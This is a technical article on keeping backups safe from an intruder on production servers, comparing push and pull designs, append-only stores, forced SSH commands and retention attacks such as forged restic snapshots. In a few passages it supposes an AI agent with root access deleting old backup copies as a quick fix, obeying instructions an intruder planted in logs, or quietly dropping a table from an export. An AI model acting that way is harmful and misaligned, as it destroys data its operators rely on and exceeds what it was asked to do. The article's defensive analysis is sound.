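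Beermann and Waldmann broadly agree about how the mode works. Beermann's criticism is fair for anyone who prunes on a schedule, as most people with limited disk space do. Waldmann's defence holds for those who have room to keep everything or who check carefully before each clean-up.

Borg 2 removes append-only mode and replaces it with permissions. BorgBackup's *borg serve* lists four settings:

| Setting | Add archives | Read archives | Delete or overwrite |
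|---|---|---|---|
| `all` (the default) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `no-delete` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `write-only` | Yes | No | No |
| `read-only` | No | Yes | No |

With `no-delete`, the server immediately rejects a client's deletion request, so no hidden deletion is left for a later maintenance job to make permanent. The administrator again sets this permission on the backup server for each SSH key.

Borg 2 also has an undo for deletions by clients with full rights. BorgBackup's *Borg 2.0 (preliminary information)* explains that `borg delete` and `borg prune` now only "soft-delete" an archive, and `borg undelete` can restore it until somebody compacts the repository. An administrator who deletes the wrong archive should therefore be able to recover it, but an intruder with full rights can also run the compaction and make the deletion permanent.

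But Borg 2 is still unfinished, and the project's page lists only testing releases of it. Debian's *borgbackup2*, the Linux distribution's tracking page for the package, shows a beta, 2.0.0b25, as the newest version in October 2026. According to a July release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github borgbackup/borg 2.0.0b22* (2026), users should expect "alpha quality" from that version and should not use it on production backup repositories. Debian's stable release includes an even older beta, so an administrator who installs Borg 2 from there could reasonably but wrongly assume that it is ready.

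For now, the shop would have to use Borg 1 and add protection at the storage level. BorgBackup suggests file-system snapshots, and the backup server can regularly take one of the whole repository. If production can reach the server only through `borg serve`, it can't delete those snapshots, and restoring one is much easier than picking out segment files by hand.

### Self-securing storage

The idea that storage should protect data even from the machines that use it is much older than these tools. John Strunk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set it out in *Self-Securing Storage* (2000). An intruder who takes over a computer's operating system can issue any command that the legitimate owner can, and an ordinary disk will carry it out. The researchers therefore moved the protection into the storage device, which would have its own processor and software and a narrow interface to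 the host.

The storage device keeps every old version of every file for a guaranteed period, whatever commands the host sends, and records every request. This gives the administrator time to discover an intrusion, see what the intruder changed, and go back to an earlier version. An intruder with root access on the host can't shorten the period, because the host has no command for doing so.

To measure the overhead of keeping every version, the researchers built a prototype called S4, which performed comparably to conventional storage. They also estimated that disks of the time could hold several weeks of versions, or more with compression. A backup store has less to record, since it receives a batch of data once a night instead of every small change to a live file. S3 versioning with Object Lock is similar to this design, although the customer has to switch it on.

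### Stores that open only for the backup

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting what a backup client can do and when it can connect. *Offline backups in an online world*, written by James L, a researcher there, in August 2019, responded to incidents in which ransomware had encrypted connected USB drives, network drives and cloud backups along with the original data. Cloud storage can't be unplugged, so James L suggested using access controls to get a similar effect. Authorised clients should be able only to create new backups or add to existing ones. When the store isn't in use, it should refuse all connections, and clients should have no valid credentials.

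If the shop's backup runs from two to three in the morning, the backup store is open only for that hour. Ransomware that strikes at noon can't reach it, but an intruder who waits until two in the morning can, so the create-only permission then has to protect the copies. The schedule must run on the storage side, because otherwise an intruder on production could open the store at any time.

The agency's later principles for cloud backups go further. In the simplest option, the service blocks every deletion or change once a backup exists, and removes copies only under a policy fixed in advance. A service can also hold deleted data in a separate area for some time, or delay a deletion and send an alert. Railway's new 48-hour wait is one such delay. The NCSC cautions that these two methods work only if somebody notices the deletion before the time runs out, and that the alert must get through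 even if the attacker controls the customer's own systems.

The strictest suggestion is to forbid destructive requests from all customer accounts, including administrators' accounts. A customer who needed to delete a backup early would have to confirm the request with the provider through a separate channel agreed beforehand. This would slow down an AI agent with an administrator's token as much as a human intruder, because the token alone would not be enough to delete a backup. It would also annoy honest customers, but they should rarely need to delete a backup early.

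### Who does the pruning

The backup store has to enforce the limit on deletion, because anyone with root on the database server can bypass a backup script that never calls `restic forget` or an instruction to an AI agent to leave the backups alone. Those measures might still prevent accidents.

Somebody else must then remove the old copies, and in some tools that requires the ability to decrypt them.

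| Store | Who removes old copies | Needs to decrypt them? |
|---|---|---|
| restic, append-only | A separate, well-secured client with full access | Yes |
| Borg 1, append-only | A client with the maintenance key | Yes to choose archives, no to compact |
| Proxmox Backup Server | A scheduled job on the server | No |
| Tarsnap | A machine with the delete key | Yes |
| Object storage with one complete file per night | A lifecycle rule in the storage account | No |

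Pruning requires decrypting the repository, which can be awkward when different people own the data and the storage. In *Rest-server --append-only*, a thread on restic's forum, the administrator of a shared backup server found that clients could not delete their snapshots, as intended. The administrator could not prune them either, because pruning required each repository's password, and the departments and institutes that owned the data would not share theirs. The owners had to either prune from a trusted machine of their own or let the storage administrator read all their data.

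A lifecycle rule avoids the problem, but it isn't safe for restic or Borg repositories. It deletes files by age, and an old file may hold data that last night's snapshot still needs.

Pruning from a separate machine keeps the permission to delete away from production, as long as production can't reach the pruning machine's credentials. An AI agent that installs updates on both machines with a single root key would undo that separation. Even with the separation in place, someone who can only add copies may still forge snapshots that cause the pruning job to delete the wrong ones.

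## How does an isolated backup system pull copies from production?

An isolated backup system gives production no login and accepts no connections from it, whereas even an append-only push leaves production with a login on the backup server.

*Push versus Pull backups*, a page last edited in 2011 for Dirvish, a tool that pulls, recommends a backup server with no user logins and no network services. Even if a backup server lets a machine that pushes backups run only a few programs, an intruder on that machine may find a security flaw in one of them. If something looks wrong on the network, a server that pulls can stop fetching data until the trouble is over.

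### One night in the shop

Suppose the shop's technician creates an account called `backupread` on the database server for the backup server to use. A nightly pull could then go like this:

1. At 1:30, a job on the database server exports the database to a file in `/srv/dumps`. Copying the live database's own files one by one could catch them halfway through a change.
2. At 2:00, the backup server connects over SSH and proves that it has the private key that matches a public key on the database server.
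3. The database server starts a program that only allows reading from `/srv/dumps`, whatever command the backup server asked for.
4. The backup server copies the new file to its own disk and disconnects.
5. The backup server saves the file as a dated copy and prunes the oldest one.

The last step matters because a program such as rsync, which copies files between machines, copies only the current version of each file. If the export has the same name every night, tonight's file replaces yesterday's, so the backup server needs its own tool to keep old versions. In *Protection against Ransomware by Pulling Backups*, a thread on the forum of the backup tool Duplicacy, one user suggests pulling with rsync and then running Duplicacy on the result, which takes at least twice the space. Plakar's *Backups push or pull* points out that only one server then needs the passphrase that encrypts the backups.

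The technician sets up step 3 by adding one line to `backupread`'s `authorized_keys` file, which lists the public keys that may log in to the account:

`restrict,from="192.0.2.20",command="rrsync -ro /srv/dumps" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... backup@vault`

The long string beginning `AAAA` is the public key, and everything before `ssh-ed25519` limits what the key's holder can do. OpenSSH's *sshd*, the manual for the usual SSH server, explains these options. `command=` sets a forced command, which runs at every login with this key instead of the command the user requested. The manual's example is "a key that permits remote backups but nothing else". `restrict` turns off interactive terminals and the forwarding of network ports and SSH agents. `from=` accepts the key only from the backup server's address, so a thief who copies the private key can't easily use it from elsewhere.

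The forced command here is rrsync, a script that comes with rsync. With the `-ro` option, it only allows reading from the named directory. According to rsync's manual, it also rejects an option that would let a copy follow a link to a file outside that directory. If the account uses the command shell bash, bash's start-up files may run before the forced command, so somebody who can edit those files, perhaps through a shared home directory, could run other commands. Switching the account to a simpler shell avoids this.

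The forced command protects production from the backup server. It doesn't limit what production can do to the copies, and a production administrator can edit it anyway.

### What an intruder finds on the database server

An intruder with root access to the database server can read the line in `authorized_keys`, which contains the backup server's address and probably its name. The login records show when the backup server connects. But the public key can't be used to log in anywhere. Even the matching private key wouldn't give access to the copies, because it opens the database server, which the intruder already controls. If the backup server used the same key for all the shop's machines, a stolen private key would open those too, so it should use a separate key for each machine.

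The intruder can also try to connect directly to the backup server at 192.0.2.20. If its firewall rejects every incoming connection, the intruder can't reach a login prompt to guess a password. The technician then has to manage the server from its own keyboard or over a separate network that production can't reach.

The intruder can still stop future backups by deleting the line, or fill `/srv/dumps` with rubbish for the backup server to collect. The rsync program on the backup server must process whatever production sends, so a flaw in rsync could give the intruder access to the backup server. Without such a flaw, the intruder can't reach the existing copies, though the backup server's own rules may still delete them.

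The drawback of pulling is that production has to accept a login from the network. A participant in the Duplicacy thread worries about exposing many machines this way, possibly over the internet. Dirvish says some Windows machines can only push, and suggests putting an expendable machine between them and the backup server. The Windows machine opens a tunnel to the expendable machine, and the backup server then pulls from there.

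### Reading a whole server

The shop's exports are in one directory, but a backup of the entire server includes files that only root can read. The guide *Transfer files between servers using rrsync* solves this by putting the backup server's key in root's `authorized_keys` file, with the forced command `rrsync -ro /`. It also changes the SSH server's settings so that root can log in only with a key that has a forced command. This gives the backup server read-only access to every file.

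Linux also lets an administrator give a program the right to read every file without running it as root. In *borg-pull-wrappers*, horazont (2019) gave this right to a small program that runs Borg and accepts only the folders listed in a settings file. The project has had no updates since the day it appeared, so it is more useful to the shop as a demonstration than as a tool to rely on.

Cedar Backup's *Securing Password-less SSH Connections* describes an older and simpler arrangement, in which a root job on each production machine collects the files in one directory and the backup server logs in as an ordinary user to fetch them. An attacker who takes over the backup server therefore gets only that ordinary account on the production machine. Cedar Backup also provides an optional forced command for more protection, which checks each request against a list of three entries. Two are for reading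 files, and the third is for writing a small marker on the production machine to show that the backup server has collected them, so this pull isn't strictly read-only.

Such lists can break when the software changes. In newer versions of Debian, the copying command `scp` uses a different protocol, so the forced command no longer receives the name of the requested file. It receives only the name of a general file-transfer program and rejects the request. Cedar Backup fixes this by making `scp` use the old protocol. Adding the file-transfer program to the list would also make the backups work again, but it would let the backup server write anywhere the account can.

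### Mounting production's files over SSHFS

SSHFS makes production's files appear as a local folder on the backup server, which can then run any backup tool on them. Akamai's *Using rdiff-backup with SSHFS* sets the folder to read-only "as a basic safeguard". This prevents accidental changes, but an intruder on the backup server can change the setting because it is stored there. Production should therefore also give the backup server an account without write permission.

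SSHFS doesn't reliably preserve file metadata, so a complete restore isn't guaranteed. According to BorgBackup's documentation, the owner and group of files will probably change unless the administrator maps them, and detailed access permissions and other attributes may be lost. This hardly matters for the shop's database exports, but a whole server restored from such a copy might have the wrong permissions throughout. Reading the whole server over SSHFS also requires a root login on production.

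BorgBackup's instructions for SSHFS can also expose the copies to production. To record the right user names, the backup server mounts production's whole file system, attaches the backup repository inside it, and runs `chroot`, which makes production's files look like the backup server's own. The backup server then runs production's copy of the command shell as root. If an intruder on production has replaced that shell with a malicious program, the program can delete the repository.

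BorgBackup warns people to use the `chroot` method only if they fully trust the client. An isolated backup system is meant to work without that trust, so it should avoid `chroot`. BorgBackup's alternative is to store users' ID numbers instead of their names.

### Pulling file-system snapshots

Some file systems can take a snapshot, which records their entire state at one moment. ZFS, the best known of these for backups, can send a snapshot to another machine, either in full or as the changes since an earlier one. Klara's *Improving Replication Security with OpenZFS Delegation* says this can be thousands of times faster than rsync. Klara sells ZFS support, but the advantage is plausible because ZFS keeps track of which data has changed, so it doesn't have to search for it.

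By default, sending and receiving snapshots requires root on both machines. ZFS lets an administrator give an ordinary account individual permissions instead, and Debian's manual lists `destroy` separately from the others. The shop could allow its backup account to read snapshots without letting it delete anything:

`zfs allow backupread send,hold tank/shop`

`tank/shop` is the part of the file system that contains the shop's data. The `send` permission lets the account read a snapshot, and `hold` lets it stop anyone from deleting that snapshot during the transfer.

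These two permissions come from *Low trust ZFS replication on TrueNAS* (2025), whose author runs two storage machines that back each other up and wanted to be sure that somebody who completely took over one couldn't damage the old backups on the other. TrueNAS, a storage system built on ZFS, lets users set up a pull in its web interface, but the pull typically uses a privileged account on the machine with the data. The best built-in restriction lets an ordinary account run only the `zfs` command with root rights, but that command can also change and delete data. The author therefore had to set the narrower permissions by hand, with little guidance from TrueNAS's manuals.

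Automating these transfers can require broader permissions on production. Klara tried syncoid, a popular tool for this, and found that it creates temporary snapshots on production and then needs permission to delete them. The `--no-sync-snap` option makes syncoid use existing snapshots instead, so production has to create its own on a schedule.

Another risk is on the receiving side. According to FreeBSD's *zfs receive(8)*, a machine that receives a stream made with `zfs send -R` destroys any of its own snapshots that the sender no longer has. If the shop pulled this way, an intruder could delete the snapshots on production, and the next transfer would delete them from the backup server too. The backup server should therefore receive snapshots with an account that can't destroy them, and use a different account to prune old ones.

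### Reading a database's log

Restoring from a nightly export loses every change made since that export. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, allows more recent recovery because it records every change in a write-ahead log. A program on the backup server can connect to the database and copy this log continuously. The backup server also takes a full copy of the database periodically. To restore, an administrator starts with the full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment. If an intruder empties the shop's orders table at noon, the shop can restore the database to 11:59 and keep the morning's orders.

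A replica is a second live database that applies each change as it arrives, so its orders table would also be empty moments after noon. It can't replace a backup, but the backup server can take its full copies from the replica to reduce the load on the main database. EnterpriseDB, which maintains the PostgreSQL backup tool Barman, still strongly recommends reading the log from the main database, because a replica that falls behind may lose part of the log.

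Some Barman setups give production a login on the backup server. The `barman` account runs the tool on the backup server, and the `postgres` account runs the database on production.

| Barman set-up | Backup server's access to production | Production's login on the backup server |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies and log over database connections | Database connections | None |
| The same, plus log files that production sends over SSH | Database connections | `barman` |
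| Full copies with rsync, log files that production sends over SSH | A database connection and an SSH login as `postgres` | `barman` |
| Full copies with rsync, log over a database connection | Database connections and an SSH login as `postgres` | None |

In the second and third set-ups, PostgreSQL sends each finished piece of the log to the backup server. To do this, it needs an SSH key without a passphrase, and following EnterpriseDB's instructions adds that key to `barman`'s `authorized_keys` file with no forced command. An intruder who controls the database server can therefore log in as `barman` and delete its backups, along with those of any other databases on the same Barman server.

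EnterpriseDB now recommends the first set-up for most users. It used to advise having production send log files too, because early versions of PostgreSQL could discard part of the log before the backup server had read it. All supported versions can prevent that. An older installation may still have the SSH key, which it no longer needs, and removing the key would be an easy improvement.

A replication slot prevents the loss by making PostgreSQL keep each piece of the log until the backup server confirms that it has it. According to the manual for *pg_receivewal*, PostgreSQL's log-copying program, the log will fill production's disk if the backup server can't keep up. A backup server that only reads can therefore still stop the shop's database, so the technician should watch how far behind it is.

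### When Borg "pulls" but production still writes

Borg's other two pull methods avoid the problems of SSHFS by running Borg on production, where it can read the files directly. The backup server opens the connection in both methods, but production writes the backup.

The first method uses socat, a program that links two streams of data:

1. The backup server starts `borg serve` and connects it to a socket, a special file through which programs exchange data.
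2. The backup server logs in to production over SSH and makes the same socket available there.
3. Borg on production reads the files and sends the new archive through the socket.
4. The backup server closes the connection and removes the socket from production.

In the second method, the backup server logs in to production and forwards its SSH agent. Production then connects back to the backup server and logs in using the forwarded agent.

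Either way, production can send Borg commands to the repository while the connection is open. An intruder on production who can't reach the backup server between backups can wait for the next one and send `borg delete` then. Both examples in BorgBackup's manual for Borg 1 therefore run `borg serve` with `--append-only`. Because production holds these rights, the backups are in effect restricted push backups, and the shop would have to protect them in the same way.

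For the agent method, BorgBackup recommends a key that gives access only to this repository, and suggests that a new key for every backup would be safer still. Its example also passes the repository's passphrase to production, where root can copy it.

The Borg 2 manual gives the same two examples without `--append-only` or a replacement for it. Borg 2 grants full rights by default, so an administrator who copied the examples exactly would let production delete its archives. Adding the `no-delete` setting would prevent this.

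The newer manual also describes a third method, for when the production machine and the backup server can't reach each other. Another machine, which can reach both, opens a port on production that forwards connections to the backup server. BorgBackup warns that this "effectively opens remote access to your backup server" and recommends a forced command. Its example command lets production run only Borg and access only one folder, but it doesn't forbid deletion either.

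### A honeypot with an isolated backup server

Few studies examine how pulled backups fare in real attacks. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes one useful case. Its honeypot, a system that researchers expose to attackers in order to study them, imitated the control system of a water treatment plant.

Attackers could log in to a Windows workstation through a remote-desktop service with a weak password. Two other workstations recorded the network traffic and collected the Windows logs. A fourth workstation, U2, was the backup server and fetched the recordings and logs over a separate network with no internet connection. U2 could open connections to the two recording workstations, but they could not open connections to it. U2 also had an SSH key for the machine that simulated the plant.

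The honeypot was online for nine days, and attackers logged in 11 times. One attacker searched for stored passwords, tried to move to other machines, and then ran Makop ransomware, which encrypted files on the Windows workstation. The researchers disconnected the system from the internet and wrote to the attacker, posing as an employee afraid of being fired. The attacker lowered the ransom to $3,750, but the researchers did not pay.

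The backup copies, which were traffic recordings and logs, survived. The researchers report that "all data was securely backed up to a separate workstation", but they don't mention a backup of the files that the ransomware encrypted. They also don't report that they restored anything from U2 or that the attacker tried to reach it.

This is weak evidence for pull, because it is one attack with no system that pushed its backups for comparison. The attacker controlled the Windows workstation, but apparently never the machines U2 fetched its data from. A write-protected push might have done just as well. A better test would give the attacker root on a machine that U2 backs up, then check whether every older copy still restores.

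### What cancels the isolation

Even with a perfect firewall and a read-only key, the backup server may share something with production that gives an intruder another way in.

| What both sides share | How a production administrator reaches the copies |
|---|---|
| A password | Logs in to the backup server with the password from production |
| An identity provider, which checks logins for many systems | Resets the backup administrator's password or creates a new account |
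| A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Deletes the backup server's virtual disk |
| A cloud account | Deletes the backup server or its storage through the provider |
| An AI agent with access to both | Gives the agent instructions, or is the agent |

The firewall doesn't protect the copies from someone who controls the hypervisor or the cloud account, because that person can delete them without logging in to the backup server. If the shop ran both servers as virtual machines on one physical computer, whoever administered that computer could delete the database and all 30 copies in a minute. Separate hardware is the simplest solution. A second cloud account also works, as long as production's administrators can't manage it or reset its password by email.

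Giving an AI agent access to both servers is an especially easy way to connect them by accident. Suppose last night's pull failed and a technician asks an agent to find out why. The agent needs logs from both servers, so the technician gives it a root shell on each. If the backup server's disk is full, the agent may delete old copies as the quickest fix. An intruder on production could also plant instructions in the logs to delete them.

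The technician can set the backup server to send out a short report after each pull, with any error messages and the amount of free space, and give the agent this report instead of a login to the backup server. The agent can then fix any problems on production, and the technician can make any changes to the backup server in person.

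## Can production cause old copies to be lost without the right to delete them?

Production can cause good copies to be lost without deleting any itself, because it supplies the contents of every new copy and the backup system deletes old copies to make room. An intruder can send worthless copies until the backup system's pruning job removes the good ones. The *Threat Model* for rustic, a tool that works with restic repositories, acknowledges that an attacker on a production machine has "complete control over new backups" and may be able to use pruning to remove legitimate ones.

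### Forged weekly snapshots

restic's documentation describes the attack on an append-only repository. A trusted machine does the pruning, under a policy of keeping three weekly snapshots. A thread on restic's forum, *Append-only mode*, sets out the steps:

1. The repository holds three good snapshots, from the Fridays of weeks 1, 2 and 3.
2. In week 4, an intruder on production creates three snapshots and dates them to the Saturdays of weeks 1, 2 and 3. restic's `--time` option allows this, and the snapshots can be empty.
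3. The append-only server accepts them because they are new files.
4. The trusted machine prunes. The policy keeps only the latest snapshot in each week, so the machine keeps the three forgeries and deletes the three real snapshots.

The intruder never sends a deletion request, and the trusted machine follows its policy correctly. restic applies a policy separately to each combination of machine name and folder, so unrelated backups don't displace each other. This doesn't stop the intruder, who can use the same machine name and folder as the real backups.

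An integrity check doesn't catch the forgeries either, since an empty snapshot is valid. BorgBackup suggests also checking the backups' contents by hand before reclaiming space. In restic, the data survives until someone runs `prune`, but the documentation warns that recovery would be messy and lose some metadata.

One participant in *Snapshot time question (possible attack)* thinks such an attack is improbable, because most ransomware is automated and the attacker would have to know that the victim uses restic and how it works. restic's documentation presents the attack as a possibility and cites no victim. But someone with root access can find the backup script on production, and an AI agent with the same access can read the manual that explains the attack. The participant's advice to prune rarely, manually, and only after verifying the backups is sensible however likely the attack is.

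### Keeping everything for a minimum period

restic recommends the `--keep-within` option for append-only repositories. With `--keep-within 7d`, the pruning job keeps every snapshot from the last seven days, so forgeries can't displace the real ones. The administrator may also notice that there are too many snapshots or that some have odd dates. The similar option `--keep-within-daily` is no substitute, because it keeps only the latest snapshot from each day.

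The protection covers only seven days. If the deletion job runs eight days after the last good snapshot, an intruder can still get every good snapshot deleted. But restic counts the seven days back from the newest snapshot, so stopping the backups doesn't make the good snapshots expire. The intruder has to add a newer snapshot, for example by letting the nightly backup continue with encrypted data.

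Older versions of restic had a worse flaw, because an intruder could date a snapshot to the year 2300 and make restic treat all the real ones as centuries old. According to *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, a thread on restic's forum, versions since 0.12.1 ignore future dates when working out the retention period.

In another thread, *Security suggestion for append-only servers*, a user worked out how many extra snapshots the remedy requires for someone who backs up every hour and keeps 30 daily snapshots. Adding `--keep-within 3d` means storing an extra 72 hourly snapshots, yet forged snapshots could still displace every good copy more than three days old. Protecting the full 30 days would mean keeping 720 hourly snapshots. The shop backs up only once a night, so it could replace "keep the last 30" with `--keep-within 30d` and store about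 the same number of copies as before.

### Dates that production can't choose

The same user proposed a server option, `--max-backdate 1h`, that would reject any snapshot dated more than an hour in the past. An administrator could relax the limit for long backups or machines with bad clocks. But rest-server can't read a snapshot's date to check for forgery, because restic encrypts the date on the client, along with the shop's orders, so that a dishonest storage host can't read them.

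The server records when each file arrived. Participants in the threads suggest comparing that time with the snapshot's date before pruning, or comparing the current list of snapshots with a saved one. restic has neither check built in, so the shop would have to write its own. The trusted pruning machine is the natural place to run such checks, since it already has the password. It could skip pruning if more than one new snapshot had appeared since the previous night, or if a new snapshot had an old date.

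Proxmox limits backdating by refusing to transfer snapshots that are older than the newest one on the destination server. In the January 2025 forum thread *Push/sync older snapshots than present on remote datastore*, Matrix9688 described forgetting to set how many snapshots a pruning job should keep, so the job deleted all but the newest in one group. The older ones survived on an off-site server, but Proxmox refused to send them back, so the rule blocked an honest repair just as it would a forgery. A reply said that this was "for safety reasons" and suggested getting around it by sending the snapshots to a new namespace.

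*Timelock Drive* (Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage device with its own clock. The drive locks each block of data for a set period, records the time of the lock from that clock, and lets nobody override the lock. After an attack, recovery software uses the latest version of each block from before the intrusion and discards everything later, whatever date the intruder gave it. When software releases a block for reuse, the drive starts a countdown instead of freeing the block immediately. If forged snapshots caused the shop's pruning job to delete the real data, a 30-day lock would therefore keep that data for another 30 days. The drive is a research prototype, with a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) between the host and an ordinary disk.

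### Thirty uploads or thirty nights

Suppose the shop's database server pushes to an append-only store, and the backup server keeps the last 30 copies. An intruder takes over the database server and uploads 30 copies of an empty database, which might take a few minutes. The next time the backup server prunes, it deletes all 30 good copies. A faulty script or an AI agent that retried the backup 30 times would also cause the older copies to be deleted, though the remaining ones would contain the current data.

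Suppose the backup server pulls one copy at two each morning and dates it by its own clock. The last good copy is from 1 December. The pull on 2 December fetches the first bad copy, and the pruning job deletes the oldest good one. After *n* nights, 30 − *n* good copies remain, so none are left after the pull on 31 December.

This calculation assumes that production can't trigger extra pulls or change the backup server's clock or retention policy, that every pull succeeds, and that the shop has no other copies. It also assumes that nobody notices the damage for a month. That would be unlikely if the intruder encrypted the live database, because customers would complain within the hour. But the intruder could leave the website running and change only the nightly export to write useless data.

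| Arrangement | When the last good copy goes |
|---|---|
| Push, keep the last 30 | At the next pruning |
| Push, keep 30 daily copies, production sets the dates | At the next pruning |
| Push, keep 30 daily copies, backup store sets the dates | After about 30 days |
| Push, keep everything from the last 30 days | After about 30 days |
| Nightly pull, keep the last 30 | After 30 nights |

Pull slows the loss of old copies because the backup server sets the schedule and the date of each copy. A push store that sets its own dates does nearly as well under a daily rule. It may lose one copy sooner, since a daily rule such as the one in Proxmox's *Maintenance Tasks* keeps only the latest copy from each day, and the intruder can replace that morning's copy by pushing another in the afternoon.

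A pull backup loses its advantage if it prunes copies by dates that production supplies. If the backup server collected dated export files from `/srv/dumps` and pruned them by the dates in their names, an intruder could put 30 falsely dated files there in one afternoon and cause the real copies to be deleted. *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?* describes the same problem for a highly secure machine that pulls a whole restic repository from a shared store. The machine also pulls any forged snapshots, and its pruning job uses their dates to decide what to delete.

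Whether 30 days is enough depends on how long an intrusion goes unnoticed. Rosenblum and colleagues cite a Google report in which the median time to detection was five days in 2024 and at least 99% of intrusions were detected within five months. After five days of bad pulls, the shop would still have 25 good copies, but after five months it would have none.

Proxmox recommends keeping a few copies for much longer, because some ransomware lies dormant before it encrypts anything. If the shop also kept the last copy of each month for 12 months, at least one good copy would survive for ten months after the takeover. That copy might be up to a month older than the intrusion, so the shop would lose some orders but could restore its older data.

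### Deletions that spread to the copies

Some tools copy deletions from the source. With its `--delete` option, rsync removes any file from the destination that is no longer at the source. If the shop's backup server pulled `/srv/dumps` into a single folder with this option, an intruder could empty `/srv/dumps`, and the backup server would delete its own copies at the next pull, even though production had no login there.

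Even without `--delete`, a changed file can overwrite the old copy. A user in *Local repository with append-only remote copy*, a thread on restic's forum, suggests pulling the repository with `rclone copy --ignore-existing`, which fetches new files without overwriting existing ones. This works for restic because it doesn't change a file after writing it. But if an export had the same name every night, the backup server would keep the first one and ignore the rest. The shop's nightly pull avoids both problems by saving each export as a dated copy.

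Proxmox has a similar option for sync jobs, which copy backups from one store to another. *Managing Remotes & Sync* explains that `remove-vanished` deletes snapshots from the destination once they disappear from the source. If an intruder deleted snapshots from the shop's first backup server, by taking it over or manipulating its pruning job, the next sync would delete them from the second. Proxmox advises leaving the option off to prevent this. The second server then needs its own pruning job, which can keep copies for longer. Matrix9688 would probably have lost the older snapshots from both servers if the sync job had repeated the deletion.

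The option is now off by default. In a 2021 patch to change the default, the Proxmox developer Fabian Grünbichler explained that it had been on for manually created jobs, though the web interface had always set it to off. The patch converted those existing jobs so that they would behave as before. A sync job set up from the command line years ago may therefore still copy deletions, and is worth checking.

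The shop can also stop a pull sync from deleting snapshots that have vanished from the source by withholding the Datastore.Prune privilege from the sync's user on the destination. In a push sync, jobs that share one user on the destination may delete each other's snapshots, so Proxmox strongly advises a separate user for each job. An administrator can mark a snapshot as protected, but sync jobs don't copy that mark, so the second server may prune a snapshot that the first is keeping.

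### Filling the store

Production can also send so much data that the backup store runs out of space. Random data fills the store fastest, because the store can't compress it or share it between snapshots. If a clean-up script deletes the oldest copies whenever the disk is nearly full, an intruder can make it delete all the old copies by sending more data.

When Strunk and colleagues designed self-securing storage in 2000, they considered an intruder who fills the device with new data, and found flaws in three obvious responses. If the device deletes the oldest versions, the intruder can destroy the history by writing more. If it stops keeping versions, the administrator can't trace what the intruder did next. If it refuses further writes, nobody can work. They proposed slowing down the machine that sends a suspicious amount of data, so that a person has time to step in. They were also wary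 of any rule that thins out recent versions to save space, since an intruder could probably exploit it.

Some later designs still let heavy writing shorten the history. *A Policy-based Versioning SSD with Intel SGX* (2021) describes Project Almanac, an experimental drive that keeps old versions for up to 56 days but deletes the oldest when space runs short. Heavy writing can cut that period to three days.

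Refusing new copies on a backup store does much less harm than refusing writes on a working disk. The shop's website keeps running if one night's backup fails, and the 30 old copies remain. But every other machine that uses the store couldn't back up either, so each machine should have its own quota. In a pull design, the backup server can check the size before it copies anything. If the shop's export is normally 10 gigabytes, a 500-gigabyte file in `/srv/dumps` should trigger an alert instead of a transfer.

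Freeing space in a full store can be difficult. restic's `prune` needs some working space, which the option `--max-repack-size 0` keeps to a minimum if snapshots have already been removed with `forget`. Proxmox warns that when a store in an S3 bucket runs out of space, its clean-up operations will probably fail too, and the administrator may have to remove stray objects by hand. Deleting files by hand in a hurry can easily destroy data that the surviving copies need. Reserving some space that clients can't fill would let the administrator prune normally.

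### Backups that stop

If an intruder stops new copies by switching off the push job or removing the backup server's key, the retention policy determines whether the old copies survive. restic's daily rule counts only days that have a snapshot, so "keep 30 daily" keeps the existing 30 however long the gap lasts. A 30-day lifecycle rule in cloud storage keeps running and deletes every copy within 30 days of the last backup. An age-based rule therefore needs a safeguard, such as requiring a recent successful backup before deleting anything or always keeping a minimum number of copies.

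A stopped export is harder to notice. If the job that writes the shop's database to `/srv/dumps` fails but leaves the last file in place, the backup server fetches the same file every night and saves it under a new date. After 30 nights, it has 30 identical copies of a month-old database and has logged 30 successes. Checking that each export contains orders from the previous day would reveal the fault on the first morning. An intruder could invent orders to pass the check, but that takes more effort than stopping a job.

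The alert should come from the backup server, because an intruder on the production server can disable alerts sent from there. Proxmox expects that a ransomware attack on the source server will often make sync jobs fail and trigger an error notification. The backup vendor Cohesity, in a report from its REDLab research group, recommends that companies show offline backup clients and unusual job data in the same console as their other security alerts. A missing morning report from the backup server should also count as an alarm.

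### Quiet changes to schedules and policies

An intruder who wants to go unnoticed can leave the backups running but make them less useful. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends* draws on hundreds of incidents from 2025 in which its ransomware negotiation subsidiary, Coveware, helped. It reports that attackers repeatedly went beyond deleting backups and tampered with their configurations, policies, schedules and stored objects, in ways that might stay hidden until somebody tried to restore. Veeam sells backup software and doesn't say how many of the incidents involved such tampering, but its staff work with victims during recovery, when the tampering would come to light.

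In a simple push, an intruder on the database server could change the nightly job to a monthly one or leave out the orders table, and an append-only store would accept the smaller copy. Pull moves the schedule to the backup server, but the database export script stays on production. An intruder could remove the orders table from that script, and 30 nights later the last complete copy would be gone. An AI agent asked to speed up a slow export might make the same change, since leaving out the largest table is an easy way to save time.

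Locking the copies doesn't help if the orders were never in them, and Veeam also considers immutability insufficient on its own. The backup server should compare each export with the previous one, including the list of tables, the number of rows and the total size. If a table disappears or the export shrinks sharply, the server should stop pruning until a person has checked. A false alarm then only uses some extra disk space. The server should also keep its own copy of the export script and report any change.

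Production should not be able to change the retention policy. Cohesity recommends that no account reachable from the protected systems be able to shorten retention, delete snapshots or override the rules in any way. In case someone still gets an account with those rights, the backup system could delay any cut in retention by a week and notify the technician at once, leaving time to reverse it.

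## What new risks come with a backup system that can read production?

With pull backups, anyone who takes over the backup server also gets its logins to production. In the shop, that is one key, which opens one folder of database exports. A larger company's backup server might hold the keys to all its servers.

### One hundred keys on one machine

Suppose a company with 100 servers is choosing between two careful designs. Under push, each server encrypts its data and holds a key that lets it read from and add to its own repository, but not delete anything. Under pull, the servers hold no credentials for the backup server, which holds a read key for each server and stores the data unencrypted.

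| What the intruder takes over | What the intruder gets under push | What the intruder gets under pull |
|---|---|---|
| One production server | That server's data and its old copies | That server's data |
| The backup server | Encrypted copies from 100 servers, to delete but not to read | Readable copies from 100 servers, to read or delete, plus the live data on all 100 |

A break-in at the backup server is far worse with pull backups, because the intruder can keep fetching new data until the company replaces the keys on all 100 servers. Restricting each key to the backup server's address doesn't help while the intruder is still on that server.

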